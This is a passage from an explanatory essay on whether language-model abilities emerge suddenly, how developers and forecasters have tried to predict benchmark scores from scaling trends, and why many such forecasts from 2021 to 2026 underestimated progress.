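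Lu and colleagues concluded that the supposed emergent abilities came from a combination of learning from the prompt, memory and knowledge of language. They also suspected that models trained to follow instructions were learning from the prompt in the same way, even without visible examples. If so, dozens of surprises might reflect one general improvement in using the prompt, rather than being independent pieces of evidence.

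Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, disputes the conclusion. He argues that a model does nothing until it receives an input and that solved examples reach the network in the same form as any other text, so he sees no good reason to credit the resulting ability to the prompt instead of the model. The dispute is of limited importance for assessing danger. If a model can do something harmful only after reading five examples, anyone who can write five examples can make it do so. However, Lu's result shows that a safety test without examples may miss such an ability.

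Krakauer and colleagues use a stricter definition of emergence, under which a curve of scores, whether smooth or abrupt, can't establish whether an ability is emergent. They look for signs such as compressed internal representations and rules that carry over to different kinds of task. They also count a rapid change, but only if it leaves the system organised in a new way.

Krakauer and colleagues also distinguish molecules, which form patterns by following simple rules, from language models, whose components have all been adjusted to fit a vast body of human text. A language model's complex behaviour may just be what the training put there. They think familiar words such as "learning" and "compression" describe most of the reported abilities well enough. Their criticism would change what we call a jump like the one in GPT-3's ability to add numbers, but not how surprising it was.

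### Whole tasks and partial credit

Where Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation holds, a jump in the score is not evidence that a hidden change inside the model suddenly gave it a new skill. Developers may also have time to prepare for a dangerous ability if the model's accuracy on each step of the task rises steadily and they measure it.

The critique is less reassuring about tasks where a partly correct answer is useless. Berti and colleagues give the example of 4237 + 5487 = 9724. A model that answers 2724 gets only one token wrong, so it scores well on token edit distance, but its answer is off by 7,000. Similarly, an exploit (code that uses a software flaw to break into a system) either works or fails, and a mathematical proof with one false step is invalid. Exact match is a sensible metric for such tasks, and the steep part of its curve reflects a steep change in what people can do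 with the model.

Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best metric may depend on what people care about. Havlík makes the related point that plotting results with a continuous metric does not change the fact that the model has gained an ability.

Partial success is enough for some harms. A clumsy fraudulent email may still deceive a few recipients, so the damage might grow gradually as models improve. Even for all-or-nothing tasks, pᴸ can be a misleading guide to when the danger begins. If a model writes a working exploit once in a thousand independent attempts, and a program can check each attempt, a thousand attempts give it a 63% chance of at least one success. Yet the same model would probably fail every attempt in a test of 100. A score of zero on such a test is weak reassurance, since even a model with a true success rate of 3% would get that result about one time in twenty.

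A model that corrects its own mistakes would also do better than the simple formula suggests. At p = 0.9, a ten-token answer is fully correct 35% of the time. If the model could fix half its errors, p would in effect be 0.95, and that would rise to 60%. A new way of checking work could therefore greatly improve performance on whole tasks without making the model larger.

Finding a smooth curve afterwards is also different from forecasting it. Schaeffer and colleagues drew their curves from the outputs of models that already existed. Someone forecasting the score of a model that nobody has trained must first predict p, the success rate per step, and on long tasks a small error in p causes a large error in the forecast. If a task takes 100 steps, a p of 0.95 gives a success rate of 0.6%, while 0.99 gives 37% and 0.999 gives 90%. A forecaster who correctly predicted that p would be between 0.95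 and 0.999 would still know very little about whether the model could do the task.

Scores from existing models may not help much in forecasting how later models will perform. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, point out that small models can be indistinguishable from one another on hard reasoning tasks, which leaves no trend to extend. They get a finer measure by giving a model an expert's written solution and recording how well it predicts each token. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still predict the important steps of the solution well.

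That method requires somebody to choose a task and supply a good solution, and token edit distance and the Brier score also require a known answer. Developers can therefore use these measures to follow gradual progress only towards abilities that somebody has already thought to test.

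## Predicting what a model will do before it is trained

If models improve steadily and their progress looks sudden only because of how it is scored, a developer with a suitable metric should be able to predict what a larger model will do before training it. Developers have good reason to try, because a large training run is too expensive to repeat and advance notice of a dangerous ability would give them time to prepare.

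### From computation to loss to score

The usual method has two steps. The developer first extends the smooth curve of training loss from small models to the planned run, using a formula such as:

loss = aCᵇ + c

Here C is the training computation, b is negative, and c is the loss that would remain however much computation the developer used. The developer then plots the small models' benchmark scores against their losses and fits a second curve. This curve is usually S-shaped because scores start near chance and level off near the ceiling. The developer reads the forecast score off this curve at the predicted loss.

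A small error in the predicted loss can cause a large error in the predicted score. Suppose that scores on a four-option test follow the curve 25% + 75%/(1 + e^(10 × (loss − 2))). At a predicted loss of 2.4, the forecast is 26%, and overestimating the loss by 0.05 changes the forecast by about one point. At a predicted loss of 2.0, the forecast is 62.5%, and the same error changes it by nine points. The small models may also all lie on the flat part of the curve, in which case many curves fit their scores equally well but start to rise at different losses.

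Even the first step takes more care than researchers often give it. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted loss curves to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters and checked the curves against a model with 268 million. They varied the hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate that a developer chooses before training. They found no regular curve when they kept the best of only 4 settings at each size, but got an accurate one when they tried 256. Smaller models were also more sensitive to these choices, so some reported failures of prediction may be due to inadequate tuning. But Lourie and colleagues warn that even after thorough tuning, small errors compound when researchers extend the curve far beyond the data.

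### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

The best-known forecast of this sort appears in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI predicted the model's final loss on a set of internal code that was not in the training data. The prediction, based only on models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation, was accurate.

OpenAI also predicted GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python programming tasks, from models trained with at most a thousandth of its computation. It did this without using the loss, by fitting a power law directly to the average logarithm of the pass rate, the share of attempts that succeed. On a logarithmic scale, going from one success in a thousand attempts to one in a hundred counts as much as going from one in ten to ten in ten. This finer kind of measure is in line with the 2023 critique of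 emergent abilities, but it requires the small models to succeed occasionally.

OpenAI therefore left out the 15 hardest problems. It sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them, and recorded its predictions before training finished. The published graph shows a close match for the third-easiest group. According to OpenAI, the predictions for the other groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems. The predictions were a success, especially since they extrapolated from much smaller models. But they didn't cover the 15 omitted problems, where a surprise was most likely because OpenAI could tell so little from the small models' results about whether GPT-4 would solve them.

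The report gives a task called Hindsight Neglect as an example of what remained hard to predict. The task is to judge whether a bet was sensible when luck made a good bet lose or a bad one win. Among smaller models, performance had fallen as size increased. GPT-4 reversed that decline, so extending the earlier trend would have predicted the wrong direction. OpenAI did not publish advance forecasts for the professional exams it gave GPT-4, such as a simulated bar exam on which GPT-4 scored in about the top 10% of test takers and its predecessor, GPT-3.5, in about the bottom 10%.

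### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict

Two authors of the 2023 critique, Schaeffer and Koyejo, later tried to explain why forecasts of loss succeed more often than forecasts of scores. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) followed the arithmetic by which researchers turn a model's output into a mark on a multiple-choice question:

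1. The model gives the right answer some probability among everything it could write next.
2. The researchers divide this by the total probability of all the listed options, which gives the right answer's share.
3. They award full credit if that share is the largest, and none otherwise.

The second and third steps depend on the wrong options as well as the right one. If a small model gives each of four options a probability of 1%, the right answer's share of their total is 25%. A larger model might give the right answer 10%, one wrong answer 20% and the other two 5% each. The right answer is now ten times as probable, but its share is still 25%, and the model chooses a wrong option. The right answer's probability therefore isn't always enough to determine the mark. If it is 40%, the model answers correctly when the other 60% is spread evenly over three wrong options, but incorrectly when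 all of it falls on one.

Schaeffer and colleagues used five model families and twelve benchmarks to test how much this matters. For each question, they calculated the correlation between training computation and the model's score, where 1 means that more computation always went with a better score. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the logarithm of the right answer's probability. Only about 40% did when the score was the right answer's share of the probability given to all the listed options, and the correlation weakened again when it was accuracy. The other benchmarks showed a similar decline.

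The Brier score had removed some of the jumps in LaMDA's performance in the 2023 study, but it did not restore the link, because it also depends on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options.

Averaging over many questions doesn't solve the problem either. When probability moves from one wrong option to another, a question's score changes only if one of them rivals the right answer, so these shifts don't simply cancel out. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together, which suggests that one could fit a separate curve to each wrong option on each question. But for any given probability of the right answer, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude, and the researchers left open whether such curves would extrapolate.

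### Fine-tuning to bring a jump forward

When every existing model scores at chance, there is no trend to extend. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) used fine-tuning to get a signal from such models. They took versions of OpenLLaMA, a 3-billion-parameter model, saved at different points in its training, and fine-tuned each one on examples of a task. Under few-shot prompting, these versions had scored at or near chance. After fine-tuning, many did better, and with more examples, weaker versions could also rise above chance.

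They described this shift with a formula:

E = k × (log D)ᵅ + C

E is the training loss at which scores begin to rise, D is the number of fine-tuning examples, and k, α and C are constants fitted to the results. Setting D to the small number of examples in an ordinary prompt gives the predicted threshold loss for a model with no fine-tuning. Snell and colleagues checked this prediction against models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, and it was within 0.1 of the true threshold loss on all four benchmarks they tried.

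To test how far ahead their method works, Snell and colleagues discarded the best of the 3-billion-parameter versions and tried again with weaker ones. On MMLU and GSM8K, they could predict when performance would start to rise using models trained with about a quarter of the computation needed to reach that point. They needed about half on CommonsenseQA and on CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical. PaLM used about eight times GPT-3's training computation, so even a fourfold range would have covered only part of the step between them. Snell and colleagues contrast their fourfold range with OpenAI's thousandfold one, but OpenAI had an easier problem because its small models could already solve some of the tasks.

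Snell and colleagues also made a forecast that they couldn't check. Meta's LLaMA 2 models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, solved at most 0.16% of the problems in APPS, a difficult programming benchmark. The team predicted that scores would start to rise at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 billion to 500 billion, if Meta kept scaling the models on the same data. The method requires solved examples of the task, and the team suspects it will work less well for agents, which have to combine many skills.

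### How accurate recent forecasts are

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 of them, or 39%. On the rest, scores fell with scale, rose and fell, jumped, showed no trend, or were too noisy to use. Results also depended on the experimental setup. Scores on CommonsenseQA followed an irregular pattern in one study and a clean trend in another, which had trained different models and offered more answer choices.

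However, Lourie, Hu and Cho called a task predictable only if its scores came close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. They classed S-shaped curves as breakthroughs because such curves are hard to extrapolate. The other 61% of tasks therefore includes some that a more flexible method might predict.

*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that a model's scores might be predictable before it is trained. The Apple team ran 130 training experiments and predicted scores directly from computation (C), using the law −ln(score) = A/Cᵅ, which can produce an S-shaped curve. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) instead describes a small neural network trained to forecast performance on 66 tasks over the rest of a training run. Patel and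 colleagues used their measure, which is based on how well a model predicts an expert's written solution, to forecast a single run.

| Study | Models forecast | Range of the forecast | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krajewski and colleagues | Up to 17 billion parameters | Up to 6.7 times the computation of the largest run used in the fit | 2.0 percentage points |
| Hu and colleagues | 70 million to 12 billion parameters | The last 80% of a run, from the first 20% | 2.0 percentage points |
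| Patel and colleagues | One model with 7 billion parameters | 18 times further along the same run | 2.4 percentage points |

These errors are small, but only Krajewski and colleagues predicted the scores of larger models from those of smaller ones. The other two teams forecast the later part of a run that had already begun. The averages also include some larger errors. Krajewski's team was off by 5.6 points on GSM8K, and it fitted its curves only to models that scored at least 5 points above chance. Patel and colleagues' average error was less than half that of a forecast based on loss, but on one set of easy science questions the loss-based forecast was almost perfect and their own was off by 4.9 points. Patel's team didn't test accuracy forecasts on hard reasoning problems.

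Krajewski and colleagues also compared their direct law with the two-step method. The direct law had an average relative error of about 2%, compared with more than 6% for the two-step versions, even though the two-step curves often fitted the smaller models better. A close fit to existing models is therefore weak evidence that a forecast will hold.

Forecasts depend heavily on the next model resembling the previous ones. When Krajewski's team trained models on general web text without the added code and mathematics, performance on code and mathematics tests stayed near chance. Hu and colleagues found that the standard S-shaped curve, even when given the true loss, made errors about four times as large on unfamiliar families of models as on repeat runs of familiar ones. Their own forecaster did better, and its uncertainty estimates were fairly accurate, with 80% ranges that contained the result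 77.6% of the time.

### Gains after pretraining

All of these forecasts concern pretraining, the long stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then add reinforcement learning, connect the model to tools such as a code interpreter, and let it work for longer before answering, and users find better prompts. Elicitation means drawing out what a trained model can do, by any of these means or by light further training.

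In 2023, ignoring the training that follows pretraining did little harm to forecasts of exam scores. OpenAI found that GPT-4 did equally well on multiple-choice exam questions before and after that training. This changed with reasoning models such as o1, because a curve fitted only to pretraining runs would have missed their large gains in mathematics.

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) measured how such gains accumulated across thousands of public models released between 2022 and 2026. It estimated the score that only the top 2% of models of a given size exceeded at a given time. For models with 13 billion parameters, that score rose from 3% to 94% on the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU that depends more on knowledge, it rose from 15% to 52%.

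Later training doesn't account for all of this. The comparison holds a model's size fixed, but developers may have used more or better pretraining data for newer models. Zhang and colleagues also compared models before and after later training, and found a much larger gap on MATH than on MMLU-Pro, which suggests that later training matters a good deal for mathematics. Pretraining computation remained a good guide to the best attainable score on most benchmarks, with mathematics the main exception. The relation between the two stayed nearly the same from one period to the next on four of the six benchmarks they studied.

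Developers can forecast some of these gains once a method exists. Krajewski and colleagues fitted a law for how often a model solves a programming problem within a given number of attempts. Using data from up to 32 attempts, they predicted results for larger models and more attempts with an average error of 2.8 points. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) fits one law to pretraining and reinforcement learning together. The researchers used four model sizes, from 20 million to 680 million parameters, and tested the law by leaving out one size at a time. They caution that forecasts for models with 1 or 2 billion parameters could be off by at least as much as the forecast for the largest size they left out. The models they tested are tiny by current standards, so the result mainly suggests that such laws are possible.

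Elicitation can also make an accurate forecast out of date. The OpenLLaMA versions that Snell and colleagues tested seemed unable to do the tasks when prompted, but could often do them after fine-tuning on a few hundred examples. Snell's team doesn't know whether fine-tuning revealed an ability the model already had or helped it learn a new one faster. As with solved examples in a prompt, the difference hardly matters to someone worried about misuse.

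### Which surprises were predictable

OpenAI predicted GPT-4's results on most of HumanEval. Few people outside the company could have done the same, because OpenAI did not disclose the model's size, training computation or data. Results that OpenAI expected could therefore still surprise outsiders.

GPT-3's arithmetic was partly predictable. Finer scoring would have shown researchers that models were improving, but they would probably still have expected the ability later than it arrived, because the improvement seems to have sped up. For tasks on which every small model scores at chance, Snell's results suggest that a developer might be able to predict a jump if the next model uses two to four times as much computation. Nobody has shown that this works for the larger increases that have often separated one generation from the next.

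When chance affects whether a model learns a task, even a perfect forecaster could give only the probability that it will. Baherwani and colleagues tested whether models could continue a repeated sequence. Below 160 million parameters, some training runs never learned the task, while all ten runs succeeded at both 160 million and 410 million.

Small models' scores on Hindsight Neglect fell as the models grew, so forecasters could not have used them to predict the later reversal. These methods also could not have predicted the leap in mathematics from reasoning models, because there were no earlier runs with the new training to fit a curve to. A forecaster in 2022 could reasonably have expected researchers to find some way of getting more out of the same pretraining, as they already had with chain-of-thought prompting. But that judgement about the pace of research would not have let her predict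 which scores would rise, or when.

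## Forecasts of benchmark scores

Most people who forecast AI progress work from a benchmark's published scores, often only a few, and an opinion about how quickly researchers will improve on them, without ever seeing a developer's loss curves. Even a forecaster who judges that pace well can be badly wrong, because steady progress does not appear as steady gains in a score that runs from 0% to 100%.

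### Why benchmarks fill up fast

A score can't rise by the same number of percentage points for ever. A more suitable scale is log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the score written as a fraction. On this scale 50% is zero, 2% is about −3.9 and 98% is about +3.9. Suppose the best models start at 2% on a new benchmark and gain 2.5 in log-odds every year:

| Year | Log-odds | Score | Gain since the year before |
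|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3.9 | 2% | Under 2 points |
| 1 | −1.4 | 20% | 18 points |
| 2 | 1.1 | 75% | 55 points |
| 3 | 3.6 | 97% | 22 points |

Suppose a forecaster assumes that each year's gain in percentage points will repeat the last one. In year 0 she predicts 4% for the next year, but the score is 20%. A year later she adds the latest gain of 18 points and predicts 38%, but the score is 75%. Adding the next gain of 55 points gives 130%, which is impossible. Her method therefore gives forecasts that are too low in the first half of the curve and too high in the second.

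Most forecasting questions are about the first half of a benchmark's S-curve, where scores rise faster and faster. Designers fill a new benchmark with problems that current models fail, and people lose interest in it at saturation, when scores are so near the ceiling that it no longer separates strong models. Forecasters who extrapolate in percentage points will therefore be too low more often than too high.

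Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many academic subjects, followed this pattern. Phan and colleagues introduced it in January 2025 and reported a best score of 8%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2% with tools, which may account for part of the gain. The log-odds of a correct answer rose by about 1.9 a year. If that rate had been constant, the score would have risen by about 25 points in the first eleven months and about 41 in the next eleven.

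### The Hypermind contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of four benchmarks from Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. Between 60 and 70 people took part. They gave probability distributions for the best score that any AI system would have reached by 30 June in each of the next four years. The first results came in 2022:

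| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in videos) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial version | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results on MATH and MMLU both fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. The forecasters had not expected MATH scores to pass 50% until 2025, and even that forecast had seemed surprisingly bold to Steinhardt, whose group built the benchmark.

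Google published its MATH score of 50.3% on 30 June 2022, the day the forecasts resolved. The previous record was about 7%, so if Google had published a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have counted as slightly too high. The score would still have been a shock, because it came three years before the forecasters expected one like it, but a contest with annual deadlines is a crude way to measure how far off they were.

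The adversarial version of CIFAR-10 tests whether systems can classify small pictures that have been slightly altered to fool them. It was the only one of the four benchmarks on which progress was slower than forecast. This worried Steinhardt because it suggested that abilities were improving quickly while a property important for safety lagged behind. The argument from surprise to risk depends on safeguards arriving too late, so it needs evidence like this. But this is a single benchmark, the shortfall was less than four points, and the forecasters had given such a result a reasonable probability.

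In July 2022, Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023. By the deadline, the records were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU, at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his distributions. Metaculus forecasters did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH but again put almost no probability on the MMLU result. At the time of Steinhardt's forecast, their median for MMLU was 72.5%, lower than the 74.2% he thought someone could get just by combining the strengths of two existing models.

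For MATH, Steinhardt had listed ways researchers might raise the score, such as training on more mathematical text, writing better chain-of-thought prompts and combining several attempts at an answer. He thought a total gain of 14 points was easy to imagine, and the actual gain was 19. He had forgotten that developers would also train larger models on more data, but his range was wide enough to allow for this omission.

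*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) says that over the two years, machine-learning researchers became better calibrated while superforecasters kept underestimating progress. The evidence for that contrast is thin. No researchers had recorded forecasts for the first year, so the claim that they underestimated progress rests on conversations, including one in which somebody told Steinhardt's group that MATH was pointless because models were so far from solving it. The evidence for the second year covers two benchmarks, and the Metaculus crowd, which anyone can join, did best on them.

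MATH also shows the limits of the log-odds scale. The score rose by about 2.6 in log-odds between August 2021 and June 2022, then by only 0.8 in the following year. A forecaster who extrapolated from the first gain would have predicted more than 90% for June 2023, over 20 points too high. Log-odds correct for a benchmark's floor and ceiling, but forecasters can't use them to predict whether researchers will find another method as good as the last one.

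### The tournament's AI questions

Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament also made their forecasts in 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute later calculated the probability the two groups had given to the actual outcomes of four AI questions, including one about QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension on long passages.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
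| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

None of the experts' probabilities for the three benchmarks would be remarkable alone, since a one-in-four event is not very surprising. The superforecasters' figures are harder to excuse. But the four outcomes aren't independent evidence, because they all depended on general improvements in language models. A person who underestimated those improvements would be wrong about every outcome in the table.

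The experts may have started with higher forecasts than the superforecasters partly because they had heard sooner about Google's result, which came out as the tournament's first stage was ending. In that stage, superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the MATH record would exceed 55% by 2024, and many of them had evidently missed the result. They raised their forecasts later, and one participant cited the Hypermind contest as a warning against underestimating progress.

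The Institute compared participants' forecasts with two simple rules, one that always predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. On the 38 questions that had resolved, individual participants did not beat either rule. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, and there was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

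That comparison pools questions about AI with questions about weapons, energy and climate technology. The rules did well partly because many questions asked about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. On MATH, a no-change forecast made before Google's result would have been far worse than the participants' forecasts. The finding is a good reason to start from a trend, but it isn't evidence that a trend line would have predicted the AI results. Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters were about as accurate as experts forecasting in their own fields, so their weakness on AI didn't extend to everything else.

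### A survey of people who follow AI closely

A group much more engaged with AI forecast more accurately. At the end of 2024 and the start of 2025, the AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, asked its readers for forecasts for 2025. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, 421 people responded. About 73% said they had professional or academic experience in AI, mostly five years or less. Half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome.

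| Benchmark | Best score at the start | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

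On RE-Bench, a score of 1 matches a reference solution by human experts. The respondents' forecasts were almost exactly right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, too low on Cybench and OSWorld, and too high on SWE-bench Verified. About a third of the respondents also gave 80% ranges. Depending on the benchmark, between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained the outcome, close to the 80% expected with good calibration.

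The near-perfect FrontierMath median was partly due to luck. During the survey period, OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 and reported a score of about 25% on the benchmark, up from a previous record of 2%. The respondents' median was about 30% too low before the announcement and about 10% too high afterwards, and these errors largely cancelled out in the combined figure.

Other well-informed people also overestimated how high FrontierMath scores would be by the end of 2025. An analyst writing for Epoch AI had expected a score clearly above 50% and thought 75% reasonable. Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024) drew only 15 forecasters, whose combined prediction was 65.7%. The middle range of their predictions was 52% to 78%, well above the outcome.

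Respondents who expected machines to surpass people by 2030 forecast these benchmarks about as accurately as those who expected it later. The later group did very slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance. A person may expect scores to rise quickly and still think important work will take decades to automate, so a year of accurate benchmark forecasts can't settle who is right about the longer timeline.

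### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute began a more ambitious exercise in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy specialists. The panel, known as LEAP, answers questions about AI each month, as do superforecasters and members of the public.

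When the panel first considered FrontierMath, the best score was 19%. The median expert predicted 75% by the end of 2030, and the median member of the public 50%. Only 23% of the experts had a central forecast of 90% or more, the level Murphy and colleagues would call saturation. The best score had reached 94% by September 2026, according to Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Todd, a writer on AI and a member of the panel, had predicted 32% for the end of 2026.

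FrontierMath scores in 2025 were lower than optimists had forecast, but by September 2026 they had exceeded nearly everyone's forecasts. They rose by about 3.1 in log-odds between December 2025 and September 2026, faster than in the example at the start. Anyone who concluded at the end of 2025 that optimists overestimate AI progress in mathematics would have been wrong about 2026.

In November and December 2025, the panel forecast scores on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% just after the survey closed. Todd puts the record at the end of 2025 at 53%.

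A reader's comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's post makes this leap look less dramatic. The test set had only 15 problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five of them. The four best earlier models had solved one each, but not all the same one, and three in total. GPT-5.2 therefore added two to the earlier models' combined total. Luck also matters with so few problems, since a model with a true success rate of 15% would solve five or more about 6% of the time. Still, a forecast for 2030 that was reached within weeks was clearly too low, and going from one problem to five is a real improvement in what a single model can do.

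The panel's forecasts of METR's time horizons, from April and May 2026, came closer. At the start of the survey, the best AI agent had an 80% success rate on tasks that take a human expert 1.5 hours. The median forecasts for the end of 2026 were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. This exceeded the public's forecast and was so close to those of experts and superforecasters that they left room for hardly any further progress in the remaining seven months.

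These forecasts look like a reasonable use of a trend. From 2019 to 2025, time horizons doubled about every seven months. At that rate, a horizon of 1.5 hours in late April becomes about 3.4 hours by the end of December. The extrapolation failed because the starting figure was about to go out of date and recent progress had been faster than the long-run average.

The median superforecaster expected an AI to first manage eight-hour tasks with 80% success in 2028, the median expert in 2030 and the median member of the public in 2037. Superforecasters had been more cautious than experts in 2022, but on this question they expected faster progress.

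### Why the forecasts missed

Anchoring, or staying too close to a number one has just seen, could explain several of the misses. When LEAP's experts made their forecasts for FrontierMath, the record score had risen from 2% to 19% in less than a year. The step from 19% to 75% is almost the same size in log-odds, yet the median expert expected it to take about five years. On LiveCodeBench Pro, the experts' forecasts imply a gain of less than 0.3 in log-odds a year between 2026 and 2030, about a ninth of the pace in the opening example. Todd admits to a version of this mistake, saying he hadn't fully grasped that, under steady progress, a rise from 2% to 4% is about as large as one from 10% to 20%.

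However, forecasters can have good reasons to expect a slowdown, because benchmark problems vary in difficulty and the last quarter may be much harder than the rest. An Epoch AI author says roughly 25% of FrontierMath's problems are at undergraduate level, 50% at graduate level and 25% at research level. But these levels didn't predict well what models could solve, partly because a model can sometimes guess a correct answer from an informal argument without a full proof. Seeing the current score doesn't explain every miss either, since the AI Digest also showed its respondents the current scores and their forecasts weren't consistently too low.

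Doubt about whether a fast trend would last seems to have been just as important. In early 2025 AI progress appeared to have sped up. Todd often hedged by placing his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued.

Ajeya Cotra of METR, who wrote the 2026 essay about underestimating AI again, made a similar compromise. In January 2026, the longest measured time horizon at 50% success was 4 hours and 49 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.5. Extending the long-run trend gave a little under 20 hours for the end of the year. Cotra raised this to 24 hours to allow for faster growth, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. She had finished third among the AI Digest's 421 respondents, so inexperience or lack of interest can't explain her error.

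By the following month METR had estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after its predecessor. Cotra didn't take that number literally, because METR's 95% range ran from about 5 to 66 hours. She was more impressed that the model had solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 tasks that would take a person more than eight hours. With ten months of progress still to come, she no longer found it plausible that agents would fail half the time at 24-hour tasks. Her new guess for the end of the year was more than 100 hours, if a time horizon that long could still be measured.

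Compromising between a long trend and a short one is often sensible, because the latest and fastest trend is not always the best guide. The AI Digest's respondents overshot on FrontierMath after o3 because they gave too much weight to a sudden jump, and progress on MATH slowed sharply after Google's leap. Todd and Cotra each compromised in this way, but in a period when the short trend happened to be the better guide.

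Some of the error came from the format of the questions. Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution forecasters could enter on some questions, and they couldn't add a separate peak for the possibility of a breakthrough. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, thought there was a 40% chance that his 90% range would have included the MMLU result if the format had been more flexible. He was 90% sure that the MATH result would still have been above his 95th percentile.

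The outcome of a forecasting question also depends on the rules for resolving it. The question is usually about the best score by any system, so one unusual success is enough, and a later failure can't undo it. LiveCodeBench Pro replaces its problems over time, but once GPT-5.2 had reached 33% on one set, the panel's question could not resolve below that. The rules can also hold a score down. In August 2023 researchers reported 84.3% on MATH from a version of GPT-4 that could run code, well above the June record of 69.6%. The benchmark's makers didn't accept scores obtained with such tools, because a program can try a thousand answers to a contest problem without insight into it.

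Low effort is another possible explanation. Hypermind's prizes were about $20 per person for each question, and some of the AI Digest's respondents predicted RE-Bench scores above the theoretical maximum. Todd describes his own LEAP forecasts as rushed. Yet paying more didn't solve the problem. Steinhardt paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with a strong record and a particular interest in AI, for a forecast of MATH scores in 2026. Google's 2022 score of 50.3% was already at about the 75th percentile of that forecast, so the team had given only about a one-in-four chance of a higher score in 2026.

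Secrecy limits how accurately even diligent outsiders can forecast benchmark scores. One person who took part in both the Hypermind contest and the 2022 tournament declined to forecast MMLU because he had learned GPT-4's score many months before the public did. Part of the other forecasters' uncertainty was about a result that already existed.

Each of these exercises recruited people and asked them all the same questions. Predictions that people volunteer tend to err in the other direction. *2025 in AI predictions*, which collects and checks public statements, found that those about 2025 had mostly overestimated AI. It also warns that people who expect dramatic progress are more likely to make bold short-term predictions. Whether AI forecasts seem too high or too low therefore depends on whether a reader mainly sees public statements or results like LEAP's.

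### What the scores measure

A forecast can get a benchmark score right and still misjudge a model's ability. SWE-bench Verified is an example, and it also helps explain why the AI Digest's respondents forecast too high a score on it. The benchmark has 500 problems from public software projects. A model receives the project's code and a description of a fault, and its repair counts as correct only if it passes tests that the model can't see.

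In February 2026, OpenAI said it no longer had confidence in SWE-bench Verified, the version of the benchmark it had created. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them (about 82). Some tests required details missing from the problem description, such as a particular function name, and so rejected fixes that worked. Others checked for extra features that the description didn't include.

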